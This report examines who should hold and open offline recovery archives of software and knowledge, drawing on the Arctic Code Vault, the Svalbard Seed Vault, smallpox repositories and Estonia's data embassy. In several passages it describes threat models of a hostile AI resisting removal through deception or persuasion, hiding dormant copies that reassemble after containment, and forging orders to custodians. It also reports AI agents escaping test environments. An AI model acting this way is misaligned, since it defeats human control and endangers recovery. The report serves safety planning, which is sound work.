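# Custody and access control for civilizational recovery archives

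## What a recovery archive is and how its custody can fail

A recovery archive is an offline store of software, hardware designs and technical knowledge that a society keeps so that it can rebuild trustworthy computing after a catastrophe. Its contents have to be known-good, meaning that someone checked them and recorded them as sound before the event that made other copies doubtful. An ordinary backup does this for one company or machine, but a recovery archive is for people who may have lost the company as well and have nobody to ask how the pieces fit together.

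Earth Magazine's *Building sanctuaries to increase civilization's resilience* proposed a series of archival sanctuaries to guard the knowledge that people would need to recover from a global disaster. Kelly's *The Forever Book* starts with a handmade book that explains how to make its own paper and ink, and ends with a "seed library" containing all the knowledge needed to reproduce the hardware and software that store it. The idea of a recovery archive did not begin with AI, but AI adds the harder question of who an archive's custodians should be, and what rules should bind them, if the catastrophe includes a hostile AI. A custodian is a person or institution that physically possesses an archive or a means of access to it, and a hostile AI is a system outside human control that acts against the people trying to recover.

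### What it would have to contain

The Arctic Code Vault is an existing archive of source code, the text that programmers write and read. GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share code, took a snapshot of its active public projects on February 2, 2020, and wrote millions of them to film designed to last 1,000 years. The film is stored in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, the vault holds the latest version of each project's source code but may leave out large binary files. Other software that a project depends on is in the vault only if it was also on GitHub or inside the project's own folder.

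Source code needs a compiler, a program that translates it into instructions for a processor, before it can run. The archive needs a known-good compiler because a modified one can insert malware into the programs it builds, including the compiler itself, as Ken Thompson explained in a lecture recounted in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). The compiler also depends on firmware, the software stored in a device that starts it up and controls its parts, and the firmware depends on the chip.

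Chips may be the hardest item on the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to build a data center that rival states could all trust, and concludes that much of the hardware would start out untrusted because any of the many companies in the supply chain could have introduced a weakness. Open-source processors have designs that anyone can inspect, but they perform far worse than the best AI hardware. An archive of inspectable chip designs would therefore probably give its users slow computers, though these may be fast enough to run a pumping station. Users would also need designs for the machines that make the chips, and manuals for both.

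GitHub has provided part of the manuals. Each reel in the vault carries a guide in five languages, according to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. A later deposit added a collection called the Tech Tree, which contains works on how computers operate and on the technologies needed to make them, a 2020 copy of Wikipedia in five languages, and a copy of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes Jon Evans, the program's founding director, as saying that nearly all of the works already existed, that none was written for a distant and unknown reader, and that the result is "not so much a guide as a collection of resources". Someone working from it would probably need much longer to learn to make a processor than to understand what one is.

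### Why the copy has to be offline

The usual fix for a compromised computer is to wipe it or restart it from a clean copy. This works only if the attacker could not reach the clean copy. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) analyzes cFS, satellite software in which an attacker could. cFS keeps its startup scripts in memory that survives a reset and replays them at every boot without operator confirmation. Programs can also save their own data across resets. Because the software does not independently verify what it loads, an operator who restarts a compromised satellite may reload the compromised code.

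An AI that had spread through the world's networks would create the same problem on a much larger scale, because it might have changed any connected backup. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour role-play at RAND, an American research organization, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading worldwide. In all four runs, the players concluded that critical infrastructure might be beyond repair in place and wanted backups they could reset it to. In one run, they added that they would need communications the AI had not compromised. The role-play did not test whether such backups would work, and the players did not settle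 who would hold them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise calls for building independent backups and replacement capacity before a crisis, because an unexpected combination of failures can defeat several protections at once. It acknowledges that drills and local incidents are weak evidence about a civilization-wide disruption without further assumptions about which resources survive and what they all depend on.

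Keeping a copy offline protects it from later tampering over a network, but not from tampering that happened before the snapshot. If a program already contained hostile code by then, the archive will preserve that code for as long as the film lasts.

### An AI that is contained but not eliminated

Custody is difficult if the AI is still present when someone opens the archive; otherwise, it is a fairly ordinary problem of locks and record-keeping. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the clearest account of how an AI could still be present. Its framework covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. It separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately works against human control.

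The response then has two steps, containment and threat neutralization, followed by recovery. Containment stops the incident by cutting off the data centers, networks, robots, factories and, at the extreme, electric power that the AI needs to operate. This step can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it can no longer act freely. Threat neutralization then removes the AI. The authorities should relax containment only after that, because relaxing it earlier would let the AI act freely again.

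Neutralization may be slow or never complete. A contained AI could still be running, and Gruetzemacher warns that it could resist removal "through deception or persuasion" or have left dormant copies behind. In one hypothetical, an AI splits itself into pieces and hides them on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them once reports suggest that containment is ending. Gruetzemacher grants that this may take an excessive amount of computing. The concern for custody remains even without this scenario, because the framework also allows recovery to begin under containment alone, before the threat is gone.

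The framework is a proposal about infrastructure, not archives, so its implications for custodians are inferred. Custodians could receive an order to open the archive while the AI is still active somewhere. The AI cannot reach film in a mine, but it may well be able to reach the people with the keys, through a forged message or ordinary persuasion. The premise that AI systems can escape confinement has some support. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that in 2026 AI agents at both companies left their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems.

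A recovery archive would matter a great deal if people replaced the network and computing equipment outright to get rid of the AI, because they would need designs and software from before the incident. Gruetzemacher observes that replacing the equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was close to existential.

### Two opposite errors

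Custody can fail in two ways. A wrongful opening is any access, alteration or reconnection that the rules exist to prevent. A failure to open means the archive stays shut or unusable when people need it.

Rules that reduce the risk of opening an archive on a forged order tend to increase the risk of opening it too late in a real emergency, and vice versa. As a hypothetical example, suppose that custodians must wait four weeks before obeying an order to open the archive, and that investigators expose half of the remaining forged orders each week. Without the wait, every convincing forgery succeeds. With it, only one in sixteen does, but genuine orders also take effect four weeks late. A city whose waterworks can run for only two weeks without their control software would lose its water before the archive opened. A one-week wait would prevent that, but half the forgeries would succeed. Requiring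 a quorum, meaning several custodians who must act together, involves a similar trade-off because several people are harder to trick than one but also harder to assemble.

This trade-off is only a tendency, because a quick and reliable way for custodians to tell a genuine order from a forged one would make both errors rarer. Custodians face the trade-off when the evidence is poor and no better evidence is coming, as one should expect during a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher encounters the same difficulty with the most drastic containment measures, which require extremely confident verification that may not arrive quickly.

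Under the framework, an automatic cut-off should disconnect by default if its mechanism is compromised. An archive has no equally safe default. Keeping it locked protects the contents but may also prevent the recovery they are meant to support.

### Five operations that need separate rules

A rulebook needs more specific terms than "opening", because custodians can do at least five different things to an archive, and how serious each of the two errors is depends on which one they do.

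| Operation | If custodians wrongly allow it | If custodians wrongly refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying | A hostile AI may learn what people are about to build, and look for flaws in it | Nobody can rebuild from the archive |
| Adding | Compromised material sits beside sound material | The archive ages and lacks later repairs |
| Replacing or destroying | The known-good copy may be gone for good | Known mistakes stay in place |
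| Reconnecting | An attacker can reach the archive, or a machine that has read it | Rebuilt systems cannot yet serve a network |
| Changing the rules | Every other protection can fall | The rules outlive the conditions they suited |

The Arctic Code Vault already treats reading, adding and removing differently. The public cannot read the code stored there. GitHub plans a review every five years, after which it may add a new snapshot, but it says it cannot remove anything already stored. A programmer who finds a security hole in an archived project can fix the networked copies, but the vault's copy stays as it was in February 2020. The same restriction would prevent a hostile AI from replacing the original with a sabotaged file presented as a repair.

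The vault's arrangement suggests some more general rules, again by inference. Corrections should be added alongside the old version, so that a mistaken or malicious correction does not destroy the original. Destruction needs the strictest control because nobody can undo it. Reading can have looser rules where the material was already public, provided that custodians treat reconnection as a separate decision, because connecting an isolated computer to a network and then bringing it back to the vault is much riskier than copying a file onto it. Changing the rules should be at least as hard as the most dangerous action they forbid, because an attacker could otherwise start by changing them.

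### Integrity, availability and secrecy

Security engineers distinguish three properties that a store of information can have. Integrity means that the contents are what the depositor put in. Availability means that people can reach and use the contents when they need to. Secrecy means that only authorized people can read them.

Secrecy, integrity and availability can conflict. Extra copies help availability, but each is another place from which a secret can leak. This conflict should be mild for most of a recovery archive, since open-source code was never secret. Integrity and availability matter far more. Secrecy still matters for some contents, such as commercial chip designs, and for the keys and procedures that control access.

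Two tools help to check integrity. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. If the method of calculation is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A custodian who wrote down the hash of a compiler in 2020 can recalculate it decades later and see whether the file has changed. The custodian has to keep the written hash where an attacker can't reach it, because someone who replaces both the file and its hash will leave no mismatch.

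A digital signature links a file's hash to a signer. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to produce a code from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the code and that the file has not changed since. Signatures can authenticate an order to open the archive as well as a file inside it.

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was made, but the file may already have been faulty then. A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but that person may have been a thief or a signer under threat. Both checks also need a computer, and a compromised computer can report a match where there is none. Neither tool protects availability, because a destroyed film cannot be recovered from its hash.

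### No published rules for a hostile AI

No existing archive is known to have custody rules written for a hostile AI. An operator might keep such rules private, but the published material deals with other dangers. GitHub says its archive is protected by a site 104 meters above sea level, tunnels shaped so that water drains out, a steel-reinforced chamber that needs no electricity, and several layers of physical access control. These measures protect against flood, decay and burglars. The Arctic World Archive, which runs the storage site, lists among its purposes perpetual access to authentic data in a secure and neutral archive. This commits it to both integrity and availability, but includes no guidance for a custodian when the person requesting access may have been invented by an AI.

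The closest published rule about AI, Lo's *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol*, addresses a different problem, which is how AI systems may use archival collections. Its principle is "no access without control". An institution must be able to show where each item came from, secure proper attribution, and keep control by enforceable contract. If it cannot meet those conditions for a collection, the protocol by default opposes broad commercial training on it. The protocol assumes that the other party signs contracts and can be taken to court.

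## Who owns the archive, who holds it and who may withdraw from it

An archive involves four rights, and different bodies can hold them. With a safe-deposit box, for example, the customer owns the jewelry inside, the bank has the box, and a contract settles who may empty it and how the terms can change. Ownership of an archive is legal title to its contents. Possession is physical control of the place where they are kept. Permission to withdraw is the authority to have material removed or copied. The power to change the rules matters most over decades, because whoever has it can change everyone else's rights.

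Dividing the rights to own, hold and withdraw from an archive affects both errors that custodians can make, because the body holding the archive can open it without permission and a body with permission may be unable to reach it. Existing institutions have divided these rights in very different ways, and one has had to return a large deposit because of a war.

### The Seed Vault's deposit agreement

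The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores frozen crop seeds inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. Norway owns the vault, and NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint genebank, operates it. The Crop Trust, an international organization that funds crop collections, helps pay for it. Most depositors are genebanks, which keep seed collections for plant breeders and researchers and send duplicates to Svalbard. The vault held 1,378,238 samples from 131 depositors at the end of 2025, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*.

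Each depositor signs a standard agreement with the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food. Depositing seeds does not change anyone's property rights, so neither the ministry nor NordGen acquires any.

The ministry takes possession of the seeds under tight limits. It must keep them frozen at its own expense, in sealed envelopes inside sealed boxes, unless the depositor agrees otherwise. If a box is damaged, the ministry must notify the depositor and get the depositor's consent to repack the seeds. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* calls this a "black box" system. Security staff still X-ray the boxes at the local airport, and the agreement allows for the possibility that customs officers will open them.

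Sealing makes it hard for the custodian to check what it is guarding. In 2023, a review of NordGen's own seed deposits found that 12 registered samples were not in their boxes. That is a small loss among more than a million samples, but a missing compiler could make much of a software archive useless.

A depositor can withdraw any or all of its boxes at any time, without giving a reason, by sending written notice that identifies them. The ministry has no right to refuse and has a year to return the boxes, normally at the depositor's expense. That wait may be tolerable for a genebank planning future plantings, but it would be far too long for engineers trying to restart a power grid.

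The ministry may not pass the seeds to anyone other than the depositor, unless that person is the depositor's successor in title (whoever has legally taken over the depositor's property) or the depositor instructs it to. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the usual but slightly too narrow summary that only the depositing institution can withdraw its seeds. The agreement has no exception for famine, war or any other emergency.

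Under another clause, a depositor that no longer wants its seeds stored or returned notifies the ministry in writing, and the ministry disposes of them. This is sensible for duplicates that a genebank no longer needs. If a recovery archive had the same clause, one letter would be enough to have a known-good copy destroyed, and a hostile AI would only have to forge that letter or deceive the depositor into sending it.

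In practice, Norway probably has more power than a depositor to change the rules, even though an amendment needs the written agreement of both parties. Norway can end all or part of a deposit on one year's written notice if a change in its own policy, or the vault's, requires it. Norway then pays for the return. Either party can also decline to renew the agreement at the end of each ten-year term. Norway can therefore tell a depositor to accept new terms or take back its boxes.

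A depositor that believes Norway has broken the agreement has limited remedies. Disputes that negotiation cannot settle go to arbitration under Norwegian law, and only a Norwegian court can enforce an award against the ministry. The agreement creates no rights or obligations under international law. Even if the ministry damages the seeds through negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new samples. The depositor is better protected by the rule that samples must already have a safety duplicate in a suitable genebank unless the ministry grants a waiver. This rule is meant to keep the vault from holding anyone's last copy.

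### Three withdrawals during the war in Syria

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main genebank near Aleppo. Before the Syrian war and during its early years, ICARDA staff sent duplicates of most of the collection to Svalbard. Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard* puts the share at 83% and reports that another 13,939 samples went to Turkey's national genebank.

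ICARDA made the first large withdrawal from the Svalbard vault in 2015. At that point, according to ICARDA, 141,000 original samples were still safely in storage in Aleppo, but staff could no longer regrow them or distribute them to breeders. A rule requiring proof of destruction would have kept the boxes in Svalbard even though the Aleppo collection was already unusable.

NordGen records withdrawals of 38,073 samples in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and 24,064 in 2019. Seven of the 2019 samples belonged to Agroscope, a Swiss institute, so ICARDA withdrew 116,484 in total. Crop Trust's *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault* (2017) gives the same number for ICARDA's deposits between 2008 and 2014, although ICARDA itself counts 116,476. By either count, ICARDA withdrew its whole original deposit within about four years.

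The seeds went to new ICARDA genebanks in Lebanon and Morocco. Staff sowed the first batch in November 2015 and harvested new seed from many of the samples in 2016, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*. By September 2017, ICARDA had returned more than 20,000 fresh samples to the vault. All the seeds from the first two withdrawals reportedly germinated well, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). ICARDA had returned 71,229 samples by October 2019, and at the end of 2025 it had 124,658 in the vault, more than it started with.

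In March 2026, an ICARDA team leader told Syria's state news agency, SANA, that the center had lost its entire original collection in Aleppo to destruction and theft at its headquarters there (*تأهيل بنك "إيكاردا" الوراثي في سوريا*). Because copies were held elsewhere, fewer than 2,000 samples were missing overall.

ICARDA's case is the best available evidence that a depositor-controlled archive can work in a real disaster, but it tested the rules under favorable conditions. ICARDA lost a site but kept functioning, with staff who knew the collection and two countries willing to host it. It could sign its own notice, so nobody had to decide who its successor was. Airlines were flying, and the Crop Trust could pay for the shipping. A catastrophe that required a recovery archive might eliminate the depositor, the transport and the funder at once.

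Withdrawing a box of seeds leaves a gap in the vault until someone grows replacements, whereas film that stores software stays in place after someone reads it. A recovery archive for software could therefore prohibit removal of the original and let authorized people take only copies.

### A foundation in a state-owned mine

The Arctic World Archive, which stores GitHub's film, already works mainly by copying. Piql, a Norwegian technology company, set it up in 2017. In 2025 the archive became a self-owning foundation, a legal body without shareholders. Piql's *Arctic World Archive Foundation Established to Safeguard the World’s Digital Memory* describes this as separating the archive from commercial ownership. The foundation's board reports to the Norwegian Foundation Authority, according to the archive's *Our mission*. The change affected the archive's legal status more than its leadership,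 because the foundation's two founders had been central to the archive since its creation, and one of them chairs the foundation.

The new structure should protect the archive if Piql fails or is sold. However, Arctic World Archive's *Our Foundation* promises that commercial interests can never take over "except under extraordinary circumstances", which it does not define. A recovery archive would have to define that phrase, because people would need the archive only in extraordinary circumstances.

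According to the questions and answers in Arctic World Archive's *Preserve your legacy for a thousand years*, depositors always own their data, and those who pay for a dedicated film also own the film. The archive owns any film that several depositors share, so someone who has paid €139 for part of one presumably cannot ask for the reel.

An independent board governs the archive, but the mine that houses it belongs to Store Norske Spitsbergen Kulkompani, a mining company owned by Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries. Store Norske also operates and maintains the vault and is responsible for its security and access control.

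The rules on access are looser than the Seed Vault's. Only depositors can download or retrieve their data, but the archive may share, exhibit or display the material unless the parties agree otherwise. Depositors can ask for confidentiality, and the archive offers a second vault at a secret location for confidential data. Display by default would suit a recovery archive, except for contents that must stay secret. It might help because the foundation would have some legal basis for showing the material to survivors after the depositor had disappeared.

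Depositors get their data back through an online platform. If they chose to keep an online copy, they can download it immediately. Otherwise they submit a request, and the archive retrieves the data from the film and puts it on the platform, which can take up to five business days. The archive's cloud storage is in a Microsoft Azure data center in Norway.

Retrieval in five days is much faster than in a year, but it relies on networks that a hostile AI might control. An attacker who could not touch the film could still block the download, alter the copy on its way to the depositor, or try to submit a forged request. These are inferences from the published procedure, not reported incidents. The film carries printed instructions for reading it, so people who reached the mine with suitable equipment should be able to read it without the platform. A recovery archive would need to make this direct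 access the normal route and state in advance who may use it.

### Smallpox virus in two national laboratories

After smallpox was eradicated, governments had to decide what to do with the virus that laboratories still held. *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011) recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) had identified 76 laboratories with stocks by late 1978. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make its main decisions, asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or transfer them to designated centers. By 1983, only two authorized repositories remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* notes that WHO had neither the authority nor the ability to verify what countries did, so the process depended on good faith.

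The smallpox virus repositories are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state research center in Koltsovo. Each government holds its own stock, but the World Health Assembly sets the terms for keeping it. In *Smallpox eradication* (2002), the Assembly authorized "further, temporary, retention" for research. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly endorsed continued retention in 2024 and plans another review by 2029.

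The supervision is much closer than at the Seed Vault. Hutson's *Report on work with live variola virus*, written from the American side, explains that a WHO committee votes every year on all work with the live virus. WHO teams also inspect both sites every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list a visit to VECTOR in November 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, and one to the CDC in April and May 2026. At the CDC, WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to address areas for improvement. This kind of international oversight can evidently survive very bad relations between the countries involved, at least while both hosts choose to admit inspectors.

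Many countries had sent virus strains to the two repositories, but it is unclear who owns the strains. Hammond, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, argues that the stocks are an international resource entrusted to WHO, and that the Assembly could withdraw its authorization or choose another repository at any time. But Third World Network also reported that France and the United Kingdom wanted the Assembly to examine the stocks' legal status. According to the South-North Development Monitor, a later resolution asked WHO's director-general to report on who owned the strains. By then the repositories had held other countries' strains for more than 20 years.

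Unlike Seed Vault depositors, the countries that supplied the strains have no right to withdraw them. In a 1999 WHO report, a committee said that if the Assembly confirmed destruction, national authorities that had contributed collections "should be advised of the plans", but it did not propose asking for their consent.

Possession of the virus has mattered more than formal authority over it. Hammond complains that the Assembly had wanted to destroy the virus for more than a decade, but the United States and Russia refused to join a consensus on a date. He also concedes that moving the stocks to a new repository is impractical.

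According to the South-North Development Monitor, Sandia National Laboratory in the United States began experiments with synthetic smallpox genes and claimed that it did not need WHO's approval because the World Health Assembly's resolutions did not apply to synthetic versions of the virus. Whether or not Sandia was right, rules written for guarded samples left room for argument about copies made from information. A recovery archive consists almost entirely of information, so its rules would need to cover copies from the start.

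### Four kinds of control compared

The next table compares control by a state, a depositor, a foundation and a treaty body (an organization that states create by agreement). Control here means the authority to permit a withdrawal. The answers are inferred from the arrangements above, since no court or catastrophe has tested most of those arrangements.

| Who controls withdrawal | Who may lawfully open it if the depositor no longer exists | What happens if the host state is hostile or captured |
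|---|---|---|
| State | The government, or whichever government succeeds it | Whoever controls the government also controls the archive |
| Depositor | A successor in title, or someone named in the depositor's instructions | The depositor has a contract that the host's own courts must enforce |
| Foundation | The board may display non-confidential material; full retrieval depends on who inherits the data | The board remains in place, but the host can change the law or close the site |
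| Treaty body | Member states can still authorize use | Member states can withdraw authorization but cannot collect the material |

The most serious problem with depositor control arises when the depositor disappears. NordGen's list marks seven depositors as transferred to another entry, always in the same country. Some of these transfers seem to be just a new registration code for the same institution, and all of them happened while a government was available to confirm who had taken over. If a depositor vanished without a successor or instructions, nobody would have a clear right to its boxes under the Seed Vault agreement. Norwegian law might settle the question, but people would have difficulty consulting it in the middle of a catastrophe.

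Some depositors would be easier to replace than others. International centers such as ICARDA account for 55.4% of the vault's holdings, and NordGen notes that they hold their collections in trust for FAO. If one of them collapsed, FAO would have a reasonable claim to name its successor, although the deposit agreement does not cover this. Two Zimbabwean institutions are in a weaker position. They deposited seeds under an agreement signed by a regional genebank in Zambia, so they may own seeds that only that genebank has a contractual right to withdraw.

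A recovery archive could avoid much of this by having each depositor name several successors, in order, at the time of deposit. The Seed Vault agreement already allows transfers on the depositor's instructions, so a similar contract could include standing instructions without a new legal device. It would also need a fallback in case none of the named successors survives. Copyright should be a minor obstacle for open-source software, whose licenses already let anyone copy it, but it is harder to settle who can order a custodian to open the archive.

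A hostile host is a problem for all four arrangements, because every archive is on some state's territory. The simplest case is the collapse of the state, when people can empty an archive without any legal authority. Looters stripped Iraq's seed bank after the American invasion of 2003, and thousands of local seeds were lost, according to Syria Direct's *بذور في مواجهة القنابل* (2026).

Capture is different because the government keeps working. If a hostile AI deceived or coerced the officials in charge, they could still issue orders in the proper form. At the Seed Vault, they could lawfully announce a change of policy and return the boxes to their depositors after a year's notice, which would disperse the archive. If they instead opened or destroyed the boxes, the depositors would have to seek enforcement in the same country's courts, for damages limited to the cost of packing and shipping.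 At the Arctic World Archive, the government could use its ownership of Store Norske to close the mine or admit someone to it, without changing the foundation's statutes.

The argument for depositor control is that it reduces how much anyone has to trust the host. NordGen's list of depositors includes genebanks in both Russia and Ukraine, and in both North and South Korea. Ukraine sent 773 more samples in 2026, its first deposit since the full-scale invasion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*. Countries at war with each other use the same vault, probably because they give up so little. They keep ownership, the boxes stay sealed, and the originals stay at home. If Norway were captured, those originals would protect depositors much better than the contract would.

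## How many copies, in how many places, under how many authorities

A recovery archive could have many more copies than a typical seed collection because software is cheap to duplicate. Extra copies help only against events that cannot affect all of them, so the number of copies matters less than what they share, such as a location or a controlling authority.

### What one shared failure does to the arithmetic

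Suppose each copy of an archive has a 10% chance of loss over some period, and losing one copy makes no other loss more likely. The chance of losing every copy is then 0.1 raised to the power of the number of copies. For five copies, this is one in 100,000.

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several safeguards that people had counted as independent. If there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys all five copies together, the chance of total loss rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00001), or about 1%, which is roughly a thousand times higher.

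| Copies | Chance of losing all, if losses are independent | Chance of losing all, with a 1% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.000% |

Going from three copies to ten lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, whereas keeping three copies and halving the chance of the common-cause failure lowers it by half a point.

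These percentages are illustrative, and the 1% would be very hard to estimate for a real archive because the event may never have happened. A hostile AI makes the estimate even less reliable because, unlike a fire, it would look for a weakness that all five vaults share.

Copies can be separated in at least four ways. Distance protects against fire and war, and a second jurisdiction protects against seizure or a court order. Dividing copies among institutions keeps one bankruptcy or captured board from affecting them all. Using different technologies keeps a single flaw from disabling every reader or lock. An archive can have one kind of separation without the others. For example, two vaults 1,000 kilometers apart give little protection against a minister who can order both opened.

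### Distance and the Daejeon fire

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out in a server room at a National Information Resources Service (NIRS) center in Daejeon. NIRS runs computer systems for the South Korean government. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries to the basement to get them away from the servers. All 709 systems at the center stopped, and full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

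State auditors found that 237 of the center's 690 backup facilities were in the same server room as the originals, and some systems lost both copies, as 김 reported in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of those in the recovery.

The worst loss was G-Drive, where civil servants saved their work documents. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that about 191,000 people at 74 agencies lost their files there, though GovTech's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* gives 125,000 users. G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had no external backup, reportedly because its storage was too large and too slow. A reposted news report, *South Korea* (2025), says the government had advised staff since 2018 to save documents to G-Drive instead of their own computers. If staff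 had saved to both, many of the files would probably have survived on office computers across the country.

NIRS had other centers far enough away to hold copies. But the same institution ran the originals and decided whether to back them up. In an interview for the AI strategy committee, an official from an agency that used the center described asking NIRS in March 2024 for disaster recovery for a system in the most important category. NIRS replied the next month that it could not build any until it had settled its policy.

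South Korea's government now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two centers each, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. A center in Gongju should be copying 121 Daejeon systems in real time by mid-2027. The committee's advisers want Gongju to be a last resort for government data, protected against electromagnetic pulses and chemical, biological and radiological attack.

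Real-time copying protects data well against a fire but poorly against a hostile AI. ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"* (2026) reported that cloud companies at another center, in Daegu, had turned down free space in Gongju for offline tapes. They chose to copy data continuously through a dedicated line because couriers usually move tapes about once a month, so a disaster could destroy a month of data. However, a sabotaged file or a deletion may also reach a continuously updated copy almost immediately, and the damage may be permanent unless the copy keeps earlier versions that the attacker cannot reach. A recovery archive is still useful when it is a month out of date, and the delay gives people some time to notice an attack.

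### Jurisdiction and Estonia's data embassy

Estonia keeps copies of ten priority databases, including its population and land registers, in Luxembourg so that the state could continue through a severe cyberattack or a conventional war, according to Digital Watch's *Estonia backed-up national data in its data embassy in Luxemburg*. Estonia calls the site a data embassy, but it was unclear whether the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, would cover servers. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this in court, so it negotiated a separate treaty.

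The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) bars Luxembourg's police, soldiers, judges and other officials from entering the premises holding Estonia's data without approval from Estonia's representative. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. The data count as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Either country can end the agreement on 24 months' notice.

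These terms protect the owner of the data much better than the Seed Vault's agreement does. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and the presiding arbitrator cannot come from either country. The agreement also covers the possibility that Estonia's government disappears. If Luxembourg cannot identify an authorized representative when the agreement ends, it must protect the data as it protects its own archives, and may give the data only to a legal representative of Estonia. The agreement has no test for choosing between rival claimants, such as a government in exile and one installed by an occupier.

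For a recovery archive, the treaty has two gaps. It gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could arrest or pressure the technicians. It also presumes Estonia's approval for entry during a fire or other emergency that calls for immediate action. Any host needs a rule like this, but an intruder could exploit it by faking a fire.

The larger problem is that the data embassy is a working data center. According to e-Estonia, the government's website about its digital services, it can run the most critical services as well as store backups. Running services requires a network connection, and legal immunity doesn't prevent attacks over a network. A recovery archive could adopt a similar treaty and keep an offline store on the protected premises, but it should probably choose a host other than Luxembourg. Monaco opened its own e-embassy there in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's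 *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, so the collapse or capture of one small country could now affect both Estonia's and Monaco's data.

### Institutions, technology and GitHub's film

The GitHub Archive Program spreads its copies among institutions as well as countries. The full snapshot of February 2020 fills 188 reels of film in its Arctic Code Vault on Svalbard. According to GitHub's *Our Approach*, GitHub has donated reels with a smaller selection to the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and Stanford Libraries in California. Two online archives, the Internet Archive and Software Heritage, also collect public code from GitHub and store it themselves.

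GitHub donated the library reels, so the libraries may own them outright. If they do, a forged letter from GitHub should have no authority over them, unlike a forged notice from a depositor at the Seed Vault.

The libraries hold only a small part of the collection. GitHub's *Preserving open source software for future generations* gives a figure of 17,000 projects, chosen because they are popular or because much other software depends on them, while *Our Approach* gives 10,000 for the Bodleian. The vault on Svalbard holds millions, so most projects have only one copy on film. Selecting by dependency should capture much of what rebuilders would need first, but popularity on GitHub is a rough guide to which software essential services such as waterworks need.

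All four sets of reels also use the same film, made by Piql, so a defect in the film or the encoding could ruin every set. The film has a rated life of 500 years under international standards, and simulated aging suggests twice that, but no reel has existed for even a tenth of that time. Long Now, a foundation that advises GitHub, notes that people can read the film with a computer or a magnifying glass. The printed guides therefore don't depend on one kind of scanner, but nobody could decode millions of files by eye. GitHub also plans to write the code into quartz glass with a laser, which would provide a second durable medium.

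Separating the reels also does nothing about tampering before the snapshot, because all of them came from GitHub's own servers.

### How libraries repair their copies by voting

Having several copies raises the question of which one to believe when they differ. GitHub describes its approach as LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", which is also the name of a system that libraries use to preserve electronic journals. About 50 libraries had tested an early version by the time Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, proposed and simulated a more secure one. Each library has its own copy of a journal, and its computer regularly checks that copy by holding a poll:

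1. The computer picks a random sample of other libraries that have the same material and invites them to vote.
2. Each voter calculates a hash of its own copy, mixed with values generated for that poll, so it cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The first library makes the same calculation on its copy and counts how many voters agree.
4. If nearly all agree, it does nothing until the next poll. If nearly all disagree, it treats its own copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the voters who disagreed, and counts again.
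5. If the result falls in between, it raises an alarm and librarians investigate.

*Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* describes a later version in which each library typically holds a poll every three months and might replace its copy if 80% of the votes disagree with it.

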